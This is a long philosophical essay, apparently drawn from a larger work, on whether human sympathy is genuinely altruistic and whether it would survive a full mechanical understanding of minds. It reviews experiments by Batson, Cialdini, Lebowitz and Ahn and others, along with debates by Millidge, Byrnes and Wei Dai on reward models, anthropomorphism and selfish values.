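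In the table, sympathy is about the same for an acquaintance, a friend and a sister, so it cannot explain why students would offer the sister a home and the acquaintance much less. Oneness can, but so can anything else that grows with closeness, such as obligation, trust or the expectation that a sister would do the same in return. Someone who says "we" about her sister and picks two overlapping circles is reporting a close relationship, but she may still know that it was her sister who lost the apartment. The students were also only saying what they would do, whereas the women watching Elaine thought they were about to receive shocks.

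Cialdini and colleagues also argue from evolution that, because relatives share genes, the self in self-interest can be located in another person's body. But Hamilton's rule is about how the tendency to help relatives evolved, and it implies nothing about what a sister wants when she helps.

May, a philosopher, argues that the appeal to merging fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments found. The appeal is certainly hard to state in a way that supports egoism. Suppose Mara literally believed that she was the person in the street. Her wish to help would then rest on an obvious mistake, and telling her who she was should end the wish. Cialdini and colleagues deny that people are confused in this way, and say that only "conceptual" identities merge. But if Mara knows that the stranger is someone else and wants that person's pain to stop, she desires another's good, even if she does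 so because she sees something of herself in the stranger.

Batson had already doubted that people merge with others, except perhaps in mystical states. In 1997 he and his colleagues tried to test the idea by varying sympathy and, separately, whether the person in need belonged to the participants' own group. Sympathy increased helping in both cases, and their measures of merging did not account for the effect. The Arizona group replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that Batson had not measured the egoistic alternatives properly. From new data and a reanalysis of old data, they concluded that overlap between self and other explains costly helping, and that sympathy alone produces superficial helping at best.

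Even this conclusion would be awkward for an egoist, because a single altruistic desire, even a weak one that leads only to small favours, would refute psychological egoism. The second Elaine experiment is also hard to explain by merging. The observers differed in what they believed about a capsule, and it isn't obvious why that belief should change how much of herself a woman sees in Elaine.

### Sympathy as the ordinary response

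Many later experiments on altruism used written instructions to change how much sympathy people felt. One group read instructions to imagine how the person in need felt, and another read instructions to remain objective and detached. If the first group helped more, imagining may have increased their sympathy, or detachment may have reduced the sympathy the second group would otherwise have felt.

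McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, distinguished between the two possibilities by combining 177 results from 85 papers, some of which included people given no instructions. Compared with no instructions, an instruction to remain objective lowered sympathy by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.55). An instruction to imagine the other's feelings raised it by 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17), so the true effect could be zero. These findings held under most of the researchers' corrections for unpublished results.

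This supports the first part of Batson's mechanism, since people seem to take another person's point of view without being told to. It also means that participants in the "high empathy" group of his experiments were often close to normal, while those in the "low empathy" group were holding back some of their usual response. But McAuliffe and colleagues examined only what people reported feeling, so their results cannot show whether the resulting motive is altruistic. Nearly all the participants were students or other ordinary adults in North America and Western Europe, and they typically learned about a single victim. The same people may feel very little about a distant famine.

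### Parental care and the reliability of motives

Sober's argument that selection can favour a parent's real concern for her child depends on such a parent helping more reliably than an egoist. He and David Sloan Wilson explained in 1998 why she would. A mother with a final desire that her child be well acts once she notices that the child is in trouble. A mother with a final desire only for her own pleasure and the absence of pain must notice the trouble, be distressed by it or expect to be, and believe that helping the child will make her feel better.

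The second mother's motivation can fail at more points. Suppose noticing leads to action 95% of the time in the first mother, and the second mother's extra step is equally reliable. The second mother then helps in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. If a third mother has both kinds of motive, and they fail independently, she fails to help only when both motives fail, which happens in 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.5%, of cases. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection probably produced minds like the third mother's. Schmid describes the altruistic motive in this argument as a back-up system that keeps a parent caring for her children on days when she doesn't feel like it.

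Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the comparison assumes the second mother's belief is an ordinary one. Ordinary beliefs respond to evidence, so a tired mother might learn that a walk relieves her distress better than helping the baby does. But the mind may also contain innate belief-like states that are largely cut off from a person's other knowledge and that experience cannot change. If selection gave the second mother a fixed, innate belief that helping her child will make her feel better, her extra step would work almost every time. She would then help about as reliably as the first mother, and selection would not favor altruism.

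Stich's objection seems to succeed against the claim that egoistic parents would be less reliable, but it doesn't show that parents are egoists. A fixed belief of this kind would also be odd, because it would sometimes be false and the mother couldn't revise it. The evolutionary argument therefore leaves altruistic motives plausible, but the experiments matter more as evidence that people have them.

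Batson came to think that sympathy for strangers may have grown out of parental care. The National Humanities Center article describes a 2005 test of this idea, in which students read about a child, a dog, a puppy or another student recovering from an injury. They felt less sympathy for the other student than for the rest, although the student was the most similar to them. A tendency to nurture the young and helpless would explain this result. If people cared most about whoever was most like them, the other student would have received the most sympathy.

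### Empathic modelling and sympathy

Feeling sympathy for somebody usually requires some idea of what is going on in that person's mind. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes sympathy from the ability to model another mind. He thinks the brain is too complex for people to work out its behaviour from scratch, as they do with gravity or a car, but each of us has a brain very similar to everyone else's. We can therefore predict a neighbour's behaviour by letting our own mind run as if we were in the neighbour's place. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy", but "empathic modelling" is clearer, since Batson uses "empathy" for a feeling.

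Sympathy requires more than a model of another person, since Mara could use a model of her neighbour to console him or to cheat him at cards. Yudkowsky describes sympathy as beginning when she smiles because he smiles and hurts because he hurts, so that his state affects what she tries to bring about.

He suggests that this response first evolved as part of caring for children and siblings. A mother who winces when her child winces will help in many kinds of trouble, and in ancestral conditions what relatives wanted was usually related to their reproductive success. Selection could in principle have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but the brain would have had to represent wanting in general. It could already model others, so making their feelings count was a smaller change. The same response would later help people keep allies. Yudkowsky adds, with some hesitation,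 that sympathy among humans seems to be "on" by default, and that people have to switch it off for their enemies. McAuliffe and colleagues found something similar in the laboratory, at least for single victims.

Modelling a person and feeling what he feels are easy to confuse because they often happen together, but in competition a player can model an opponent without sharing his feelings. In the discussion below a post by Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, a reader describes winning a strategy game with a sudden comeback and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. The reader is modelling the opponent well and enjoying the predicted dismay. Against a weaker player who is trying hard, the same reader feels pity, which also differs from what the weaker player feels.

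Yudkowsky's other example is an artificial agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It may have to deal with humans to do this, and it can predict their behavior by building a separate model of them, without putting its own mind into a similar state. It would see humans as complicated machines with buttons to press. If such an agent is possible, understanding a mind does not guarantee caring about it, and we need to explain why humans do both.

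### Whether sympathy comes free with learning

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge proposes that sympathy could have arisen without selection adding it. Any animal with flexible behaviour has few innate rewards, such as food and warmth, but may meet endless different situations. Its brain therefore needs a learned reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's representation of it. The model generalises, so situations with similar representations get similar predictions.

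Millidge then argues that "I am being hugged" and "he is being hugged" will have similar representations. A brain with separate concepts for itself and for everyone else would need at least twice as much storage and twice as much experience. It is more efficient to have one concept of a hug and to note who is getting it. So a reward model that has learned to value one's own hugs will also predict some reward when someone else gets one. Millidge says that the model may "mis-generalize" in this way even if every innate reward is selfish. He thinks evolution later shaped this generalization, often by suppressing it towards rivals.

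Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would soon remove the overlap. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta. If she dislikes the taste, that pleasure will fade within a few bites. Adults routinely have separate feelings about the two foods. The differences between Byrnes eating tofu and his friend Ahmed eating it matter at least as much, since Byrnes gets a pleasant taste and a full stomach only when he eats it himself.

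A toy reward model makes the disagreement precise. It has two weights, u and v, and predicts a reward of u + v when one is hugged oneself and u when somebody else is hugged. The actual rewards are 1 and 0, respectively. After each hug, every weight used in the prediction moves by a fifth of the prediction error.

Suppose both weights start at 0 and a baby experiences only her own hugs. The weights always move together, so each settles at 0.5. She then correctly predicts a reward of 1 for her own hug, but she also predicts a reward of u, or 0.5, for someone else's, which is Millidge's sympathy. Now let her alternate between seeing another child get a hug and getting one herself. Seeing the first hug brings her no reward, so u falls to 0.4. Her own next hug is more rewarding than the 0.9 she now predicts, so both weights rise by 0.02. After ten such pairs u is about 0.17, and after twenty it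 is about 0.07. It approaches 0 while v approaches 1. In the limit, she is purely selfish about hugs, though she still uses one concept of a hug for everybody.

The efficiency argument therefore supports less than Millidge needs. The two events can share nearly all of their representation, and a single differing feature is enough for the reward model to treat them differently. Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap and that people model one another by default, but he objects to inferring shared motivation from shared concepts.

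Sympathy would last if something stopped the correction. Seeing Ahmed in pain might make Byrnes wince, and if his brain counted the unpleasantness of wincing as a real punishment, there would be no error to correct. But this would be the kind of special mechanism that Byrnes says is necessary, and he asks those who rely on one to explain how it works. Another of his readers suggests that no extra circuit is needed if children grow up dependent on others, since a parent's well-being then predicts their own. Byrnes answers that people drop such lessons when circumstances change. As a child he learned that it was dangerous and illegal for him to drive, but once he was old enough, he drove without hesitation.

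Millidge also reports that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and that rats will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. These findings suggest that some response to others' pain is widespread among mammals. They don't show that this response is a by-product of learning, because selection could have added the same circuit to a common ancestor. The lever result also doesn't establish concern for the other rat, since a rat that merely disliked the sight and sound of another's pain would leave the lever alone too. Distinguishing the two motives would require something like the Elaine design, which offers an easy escape.

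Millidge also predicts that people will feel most for those most similar to themselves, because similar individuals have similar representations. He cites large studies in which people feel more for members of their own group, and for species more closely related to ours. The puppy in the 2005 experiment is a problem for this view, since the students had far more in common with one another than with a dog. A defender could say that the students' brains represent puppies as close to themselves because puppies are helpless, but without an independent measure of closeness, the prediction is then very hard to test.

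In later posts Byrnes sketched the mechanism he thinks is responsible for altruism. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024) proposes that innate circuits in the brainstem detect when one is thinking about another person. Modelling that person produces a brief echo of their feeling. The circuits process the echo as information about the other person and produce a real reward or punishment, depending on whether that person registers as a friend or an enemy. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025) he calls one part of this "Sympathy Reward". A friend's happiness is then rewarding in itself, as food is to a hungry person, so the learned reward model has no mistaken prediction to unlearn. The proposal also explains why people sometimes avoid thinking about those who suffer, since such thoughts would bring punishment.

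Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about learning. Adults feel strong sympathy even though they have had decades to learn that another person's meal does not relieve their own hunger. The circuit he proposes is still a hypothesis, and nobody has found it in the detail he describes.

### Whether sympathy is a value or an error

On Millidge's account, Mara's sympathy began, in a clear sense, as an error, because her reward model wrongly predicted something good for her. This doesn't show that an idealised Mara, who makes no errors, would feel no sympathy, since the model's mistake is not a mistake in anything Mara believes. When she wants Ahmed to be comfortable, she doesn't think that she will feel his comfort. Telling her that she won't would give her no new information, and her desire could remain exactly as it was. If she wants his comfort for its own sake, her motive is altruistic,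 and the misprediction is part of how she came to have it.

An idealisation that gave Mara more knowledge would therefore not change this sympathy unless it also let her reward model keep learning from experience, which in the toy example reduces u to 0. Someone designing an extrapolation would have to decide whether those later adjustments count as Mara reasoning better or only as Mara changing, and Millidge's account alone is not enough to settle the question.

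If Byrnes is right, the difficulty doesn't arise in this form. The circuit for sympathy supplies its own reward, so concern for Ahmed is no more a failure of learning than hunger is. The circuit could still respond to the wrong things, because the brain has to use some cue to detect a person, and that cue can be present when no person is. Mara's sympathy for Ahmed would then involve no mistake, but her pity for the robot might depend on a false signal that a person is there.

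## Testing whether sympathy depends on anthropomorphising

If Mara pities the robot because of a false signal, a sceptic may ask whether her sympathy for people is any different. She imagines Ahmed's fear by assuming his mind is like her own, and she does much the same with the robot in the cupboard. In *What if sympathy depends on anthropomorphizing?*, Wei Dai asks whether she would stop doing this with both of them once she understood how they work.

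The post opens with a comment by another forum member, steven0461, about preferences that rest on a mistaken picture of the world. He would rather discard these preferences than translate them into the terms of a better picture. He would then let his mind produce new ones, which he expects it to do partly through empathy. This plan works only if he still has that empathy after he acquires the better picture, and Wei Dai worries that acquiring it might weaken his empathy.

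### The blue-minimising robot

Wei Dai's example comes from *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Yvain, 2011), which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote under a pen name. The robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera across the scene, and fires at any area where the blue in the image exceeds a threshold. Someone watching would think the robot wants to rid the world of blue things, and might even start to take its side.

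Yvain then imagines the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot could get rid of the blue by destroying the projector, but it fires through the hologram every time. Next he imagines a lens over the camera that makes yellow things look blue. A robot that wanted fewer blue things would resist the lens or correct for it, but this one starts shooting at yellow things because its program contains nothing about lenses. Yvain concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", so it never had a goal for anyone to sympathise with.

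He also imagines that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching it act. The module decides that it is on a quest against blue, and once the lens is on, it may be horrified at what it is doing. An observer could lose all sympathy for the laser program and still feel sorry for the module. Wei Dai asks whether that sympathy would last only until the observer understood the module just as well. If it would, the same might happen with people, since the human brain is a mechanism too.

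The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. We sympathise with something to the extent that we model it as like ourselves.
2. A mechanical explanation of how it works displaces that model.
3. So our sympathy for it falls as our understanding grows.
4. An idealised agent understands completely how everyone works.
5. So an idealised agent may sympathise with no one.

Wei Dai raises this as a possibility and doesn't say that he accepts the conclusion. The first two premises are claims about human psychology, so experiments can bear on them. The fourth is an assumption about how far the idealisation goes. The argument also doesn't imply that sympathy is a mistake. An idealised Mara could lose her sympathy, as she might lose her sense of smell, without discovering anything wrong with it.

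### Why people see minds in machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the best-known theory of anthropomorphising. When people meet something unfamiliar, they start from what they know best, which is themselves and other humans. The more readily the thing brings that knowledge to mind, the more human they take it to be. Two motives also lead people to anthropomorphise. People who lack company look for it in pets and gadgets, and people who need to predict a thing's behaviour may treat it as having intentions because they know how to reason about intentions.

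Mara's robot clearly involves the first factor. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley thinks that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 framework for research on robots, adds gestures and apparent membership of one's own group to these cues.

The motive to predict matters more for Wei Dai's argument, because it implies that people will see more of a mind in what they understand less. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They first asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two answers correlated at 0.52. When they asked 63 other students about "beliefs and desires" instead, the correlation was 0.34. But students who know little about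 computers may both have more trouble with them and describe them more loosely, so the researchers then ran an experiment.

In the experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. For example, half the people read that the owner of Clocky, a furry alarm clock, could program it either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed the snooze button. The other half read only that it would do one or the other. Everyone then rated how far each gadget had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.02 for gadgets described as unpredictable and 1.69 for those described as predictable. In a later experiment, people also anthropomorphised more when they had an incentive to predict correctly.

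These results give premise 2 some support, at least for gadgets. But the effect is small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most people did not think Clocky had much of a mind. In a brain-imaging study with 23 volunteers, Waytz and colleagues found that thinking about unpredictable gadgets and thinking about other people's minds involve similar brain activity. Epley takes this as a sign that talk of gadgets having minds may be more than metaphor. But readers can follow the thoughts of a character in a novel without believing that the character exists, and they presumably use the same parts of the brain to do it.

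People can also see a mind in something without sympathising with it. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient than the others, and in a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 73% of people said they curse their computers. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner distinguished two kinds of mental capacity that people attribute to things. Experience includes the capacity to feel pain or fear, and agency includes the capacity to plan and act. Someone cursing a computer attributes agency to it. But the respondents' reluctance to harm a character in the 2007 study depended mainly on how much experience they thought it had, which is what Mara attributes to her robot.

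People can hesitate to hurt even a very simple machine. In 2015 Kate Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a small toy robot with a mallet. Those who scored high on a sympathy questionnaire hesitated more, and this connection was stronger when the robot came with a backstory.

Premise 1 therefore needs correcting. Sympathy seems to depend less on how much a thing resembles us overall than on whether it seems to feel. The students who felt more sympathy for a puppy than for another student are an example. An idealised Mara might learn that an octopus's nervous system is very different from hers and still believe that the octopus can feel pain.

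Premise 2 also looks weaker when the thing is a person. Waytz and colleagues observe that young children anthropomorphise animals freely and do so less as they learn more about them. These children stop using the human model because it fits animals poorly. The model fits Ahmed well, and a complete theory of his brain would have to explain why Mara could predict him so accurately by imagining herself in his place. She also has more than one way to think about his mind. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, distinguishes simulating another's mental processes from inferring them from general knowledge. If a mechanical theory left Mara with no use for simulation, she could still infer that Ahmed is in pain.

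### What clinicians felt about biological explanations

The most direct evidence that mechanical explanation can reduce sympathy for people comes from psychiatry. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) had American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health professionals read descriptions of fictitious patients along with explanations of their symptoms. Some explanations were about genes and the brain, and others were about the patient's life history.

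In the first study, 132 clinicians read about patients with schizophrenia or social phobia, and in the second, 105 read about patients with depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder. Each clinician read about four patients, one for each combination of disorder and explanation. The researchers varied which explanation went with which patient, so the symptoms couldn't produce a difference in responses to the explanations. After each description, the clinicians rated how well 18 adjectives described their feelings about the patient. Six adjectives, including "compassionate" and "tender", measured sympathy, and six others, including "upset" and "disturbed", measured the clinician's own distress.

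The clinicians reported less sympathy after the biological explanations in both studies. A common measure of effect size is the share of variance an effect explains after the other factors in the design are removed. This share is F/(F + d), where F is the test statistic and d is its error degrees of freedom. It was 32.66/(32.66 + 122), or about 0.21, in the first study and about 0.15 in the second. Psychiatrists reported less sympathy than the other clinicians overall, but the type of explanation made a difference in both groups. Distress did not follow the same pattern, so the life histories had not simply upset people more.

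In a third study, 106 clinicians read explanations that mixed biological and psychosocial factors. A mostly biological explanation combined four biological factors, such as unusual genes or brain activity, with one psychosocial factor, such as childhood trauma or bereavement. A mostly psychosocial explanation reversed the proportions. The clinicians again felt less sympathy when the explanation was mostly biological, with an effect size of about 0.08.

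This evidence on Wei Dai's question has several limits. Only 13% to 17% of the invited clinicians took part, and they were reacting to short written descriptions. Lebowitz and Ahn also compared the two explanations only with each other, so the biological explanation may have reduced sympathy, or the life-history explanation may have increased it. Lebowitz told PsychiatryOnline that therapists who read biological explanations may still feel a great deal of empathy.

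A bigger problem is that the clinicians who read about biology did not understand the patient better. The researchers deliberately kept the amount of information roughly equal, so a clinician who learned more about a patient's genes learned less about her bereavement. For every disorder except schizophrenia, clinicians in the first two studies rated the biological explanation as less useful for tasks such as planning treatment and understanding causes. Premise 2 is about adding a mechanical explanation to what one already knows, but these studies replaced one kind of knowledge with another. A better test would give everyone the same life history and also tell half of them about the biology.

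Lebowitz and Ahn suggest two reasons for the effect. The first is that biological explanations make a patient seem like a system of interacting parts. If so, an idealised agent with a complete mechanical understanding of everyone might see everyone that way. The second is that people treat genes and brain chemistry as a fixed essence that makes patients a different kind of person. This is a factual mistake, since healthy people's feelings depend on their brains too, and more knowledge would correct it. If the second reason accounts for most of the effect, an idealised agent should feel more sympathy for the patients than the clinicians did. Lebowitz and Ahn think the harm is less likely when clinicians understand that biology constantly interacts with other causes.

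Mechanical explanations also affect other attitudes. Lebowitz and Ahn describe an experiment in which trial judges gave a convict a shorter sentence when they had a biological explanation of his psychopathy, perhaps because they blamed him less. But *Languaging psychopathology*, a 2024 review, reports that neurobiological explanations may not reduce blame, and that they are associated with seeing patients as more dangerous and less likely to recover.

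Evidence from practice is harder to interpret. A Greek study, *Dehumanization of Hospitalized Patients and Self-Dehumanization by Health Professionals*, found that hospital doctors and nurses viewed patients in mechanical terms more than the general public did. This could come from medical knowledge or from working with many sick people every day. A concrete case may also have the opposite effect. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* describes an earlier experiment by Kim, Ahn, Johnson and Knobe in which clinicians gave more weight to biology and less to psychology when they read about symptoms in the abstract than when they read about a particular person. Mara's understanding of brains in general might therefore affect her less once Ahmed is in front of her.

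### Explaining a mind and explaining it away

One person who replied to Wei Dai in 2011 thought the hypothesis too improbable to worry about, and expected the brain to "explain the mind rather than explaining it away". Fire illustrates the difference. Chemists once thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. The discovery that burning is a reaction with oxygen explained fire, but it explained phlogiston away by showing that there was no such substance.

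In Yvain's account of the robot, the hologram and the lens reveal that it never had a goal, only a rule about pixels. A theory of Ahmed's brain would still have to account for his fear. Premise 2 treats these two kinds of explanation as if they were the same. It is reasonable to lose sympathy with the laser program after learning that it had no goal, but learning how Ahmed's neurons work would not show that he had no fear.

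This reply explains why sympathy for Ahmed would still be appropriate, but it doesn't settle whether Mara would still feel it. She might know that his fear is real, yet no longer feel moved by it.

The thread offers only anecdotes on that question. One commenter reported feeling less empathy after understanding particular things about people, but still felt for those who complained of not fitting in, even when their upbringing and quirks seemed to explain it. Another pointed out that people who repeat headlines denying free will and morality still help their friends move house. Someone cautioned in reply that a person who keeps professing a belief may eventually act on it. A third commenter said that people understood him or her pretty well and still sympathised, and someone answered that this was a tribute to the commenter's skill at imitating human thought.

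A more useful reply was that understanding people reduces only the *minimum* amount of empathy one needs. A person who cannot otherwise predict her neighbours has to imagine being in their place, and the same commenter said that people who refuse to do so end up seeing others as innately evil. An idealised agent with a complete theory of people would not have this practical reason for empathy. It could treat them as machines with buttons to press, as the paperclip-making agent in *Sympathetic Minds* does.

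But the theory wouldn't force Mara to do so. She could know all about Ahmed's brain and still imagine what his day is like, just as a musician who learns the physics of strings can still hear a tune. If she wants him to be well, she has a reason to keep imagining his day, because it helps her keep in mind what she cares about. With the mechanical explanation, she no longer needs empathic modelling to predict what he will do, but this would displace her sympathy only if her sympathy depended entirely on that need.

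### Stress and cortisol

Another commenter accepted that a technical description may not move us, but said that if we care about someone's "stress" and not about the same person's elevated adrenaline and cortisol, "that's a problem with our caring". Someone replied that the words suggest different remedies, since hearing about stress makes us think of getting the person out of a stressful place, while hearing about hormones makes us think of a drug. The person who replied added that anyone untroubled by this should apply the same logic to "happiness". If happiness were just a chemical state, supplying the chemical would presumably do as well as anything else.

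Both commenters have a point, because the two descriptions may or may not refer to the same thing. Suppose Mara would pay £10 to relieve Ann's headache but nothing to relieve the headache of the woman in room 4. If Ann is the woman in room 4, Mara either doesn't know this or is inconsistent. An idealised Mara would know, so she would have to care about both headaches or neither.

Stress and raised cortisol are not related in this way. A drug could lower Ahmed's cortisol while he remained frightened of losing his job, and exercise could raise it while he enjoyed himself. It is therefore sensible to care more about his stress than about his cortisol, which matters only when it affects how he feels or what happens to him. But a full description of his body that included everything about his fear would describe the same fear that Mara already cared about.

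She could be consistent either by starting to care about the state under its technical name or by ceasing to care about Ahmed's fear. The first seems much more reasonable. The technical description leaves her unmoved because she can't tell from it what Ahmed's day is like. Someone who can't read music may be equally unmoved by a page of notation, but that isn't evidence that the piece is dull.

Steven0461's plan to generate new preferences from a better picture of the world is risky for this reason. If the designers of an extrapolation gave Mara the cortisol figures and asked how much they mattered, she might say "not at all", and her answer would mainly reflect how the designers had presented the facts. They would need to let her recognise the figures as a description of someone's distress before recording her answer as a value.

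### Concern for one's own future

A commenter also replied that the argument proves too much, because "self-concern beyond the immediate moment just *is* empathy and sympathy for oneself". Suppose Mara sees a dentist today to avoid a toothache next March. She can't feel that toothache now, so she has to imagine her future self feeling it. If a full mechanical explanation displaces sympathy for Ahmed, an equally full explanation of Mara's own brain should displace her sympathy for her future self, and the idealised Mara would stop looking after her teeth.

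Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt premise 2, and anyone who accepts it still can't use Wei Dai's argument to recommend selfishness, because egoists normally care about their own futures.

The reply assumes, perhaps wrongly, that prudence and sympathy work in the same way. In the toy reward model, experience corrected the baby's prediction that another child's hug would be rewarding, and confirmed the prediction about her own. Similarly, Mara herself will have the toothache in March, so her brain can learn from the result of today's decision. Her prudence could therefore last even if imagining her future self no longer moved her. The idealised Mara would then be prudent but unsympathetic, the outcome the commenter hoped to rule out.

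The reply is stronger as a point about reasons. If someone tells Mara that Ahmed's toothache is "only" nerve signals and so isn't worth her concern, she can answer that her own toothache next March will be only nerve signals too. The mechanical explanation doesn't answer the separate question of whether the woman in March is the same person as Mara.

### False, true and missed attributions

From the replies, we can tell how correcting Mara's beliefs affects her sympathy. Let w be the weight she gives to a unit of a being's welfare if it can feel, and let q be her confidence that it can. Her concern for a unit of apparent distress is then wq. Learning the facts affects this concern differently in three cases.

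| What Mara sees | w | q before | q after | Concern before | Concern after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion robot that feels nothing | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A stranger in distress | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A paralysed stranger she wrongly thinks unconscious | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

She falsely attributed distress to the robot, like someone who feels sorry for a thermostat because it is "struggling" to keep a room warm. Her concern disappears when she learns the truth, but w does not change, so she would care as much as before about a small creature with large eyes that really could suffer. Correcting the belief also reverses her embarrassing preference for sparing the robot one unit of distress over sparing a stranger two, because once q for the robot falls below 0.8, its one unit counts for less than the stranger's two.

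She may still wince when someone shuts the cupboard, just as one of two equal lines can still look longer after she has measured them. The test of her values is whether she still wants to let the robot out for its own sake once she knows it has no welfare.

Wei Dai's argument depends on the case of the stranger. Mara believed that the stranger could suffer, and she was right, so learning how the suffering works gives her no reason to lower q. If her concern falls anyway, w must have changed, and an extrapolation that allowed this would be doing something other than correcting her beliefs.

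When Mara has failed to notice a mind, learning more should increase her concern. A paralysed patient who is awake but can't move or speak gives her almost none of the usual cues, so she pities the patient too little. Her reliance on those cues also makes her pity a robot too much. A general policy of distrusting anthropomorphism would correct only her error about the robot.

*Radical Empathy*, by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is about mistakes of this second kind. It argues that intuition and convention are poor guides to who deserves moral concern, because respectable people have so often dismissed whole populations. It argues for extending empathy to everyone who should have it, but not to chairs and tables. If every definable object counted, every action would help something and harm something else, and nobody could decide what to do.

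The essay's historical evidence also suggests that recognising a mind isn't always enough for sympathy. One example, taken from Peter Singer, is a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC that praises a soldier for killing seven men and for having "brought sorrow to no one". Whoever wrote this probably knew that the seven men's families could grieve. Their q was close to 1, but their w for foreigners was close to 0, so more facts about foreign brains would not have made them much more sympathetic.

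In many real cases, q is between 0 and 1. *Radical Empathy* leans against the view that chickens merit moral concern, but considers that judgment unreliable and supports putting significant resources into farm animal welfare. If Mara thought that a fish had a 20% chance of being able to feel pain, and would give a fish's real pain the same weight as a stranger's, her concern would be 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. She would then put a fish's apparent pain before a stranger's only if it were more than five times as great.

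Chatbots are difficult to place for the same reason. *The AI Welfare Movement’s Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, had a fan base by the time it approached retirement in January 2026. Its users liked what the company called its "distinctive character". Their attachment is weak evidence about whether the model can feel, because fluent speech is a cue that leads people to attribute a mind. Engineers can describe the model mechanically, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since a scientist could in principle describe Ahmed the same way.

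A correct theory of which mechanisms produce feelings would settle the question, but there is no agreed theory. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that computation, however complex, cannot give rise to consciousness. If Seth is right, a chatbot has no more feelings to sympathise with than the thermostat does. If he is wrong, some present or future chatbot could have feelings, as the paralysed patient does, although unlike the patient it would be able to talk.

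### If consciousness itself is misconceived

So far, q has measured Mara's confidence that a being can feel, which assumes that it's clear what feeling is. Some philosophers think that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it doesn't exist, though one of Wei Dai's commenters thought it a bit of a contradiction to call subjective experience an illusion. If an idealised Mara found that something like these philosophers' view was true, q would seem to be 0 for everyone, and Ahmed's case would look like the robot's.

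In the discussion of Yvain's robot, Wei Dai described a machine with this kind of problem. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. Unlike Yvain's robot, it has a goal, which is to minimise the number of blue cells. Those cells don't exist in the real world, so nothing in the machine's design determines what it "actually" wants.

A commenter replied that people differ from this machine because one can ask them. The commenter would respond to such a discovery about the world by admitting to having only guesses about what to want and deferring to a smarter version of themselves. Another took this to mean that our real values come from the fact that we are philosophers. A third pointed out that philosophical intuitions vary between people much more than basic desires do, so an extrapolation that relied on them might give very different results for different people.

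Someone else in the same discussion suggested a firmer starting point. Pleasure and pain motivate people, and a better theory can't show that they don't exist. If Mara had a toothache when she learned that consciousness was misconceived, the toothache would still keep her awake and she would still want it to stop. Whatever her condition was called in the correct theory, she could recognise it as what she used to call pain. She could then translate her old concern into a concern about states like that one, and q would be her confidence that another being can be in them.

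Ahmed has such states too. If, according to the new theory, his toothache is less than he thought, so is Mara's. She might still call the dentist for herself and not for him, but her reason for putting herself first must have been something other than the discovery about consciousness.

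## Finding out how a mind comes to favour itself

Natural selection explains why creatures that looked after themselves became common, but not how they came to favour themselves. Mara's brain has to distinguish her from everybody else in order to favour her, but the genes that built it couldn't contain a description of her, because they came together before she had a name, a face or any memories. If she had an identical twin, the twin would have the same genes but would favour herself instead of Mara.

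Wei Dai starts from this problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* He assumes that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, and asks how one would program selfishness into a machine. He thinks the available designs might help us understand what selfish values are, though he doesn't recommend building such a machine.

If Mara and her twin each want the last seat in a lifeboat to go "to me", they have the same preference, but each wants a different person to get the seat. A preference that refers to "me" in this way is an indexical preference. "The last seat should go to Mara" is not indexical, and two people who both wanted that would agree on who should get the seat.

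### Three designs for a selfish agent

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Wei Dai lists three ways to make such an agent selfish. Suppose Mara and Ahmed both have a toothache and there is only one painkiller.

In the perception-based design, utility depends on what the agent perceives. Wei Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that receives rewards as part of its input and acts to get as much reward as it can. If Mara were built this way, she would take the tablet because she would feel the relief. She would not need any idea of who she is, because only one body's nerves lead to her brain.

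In the fixed-description design, utility depends on the state of the world, and the utility function contains a description of the agent from the start. With this design, Mara would take the tablet because her utility function counts the comfort of a woman with certain fingerprints and not Ahmed's. An engineer could build a robot this way by giving it a serial number. Wei Dai doesn't think the design fits people, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description.

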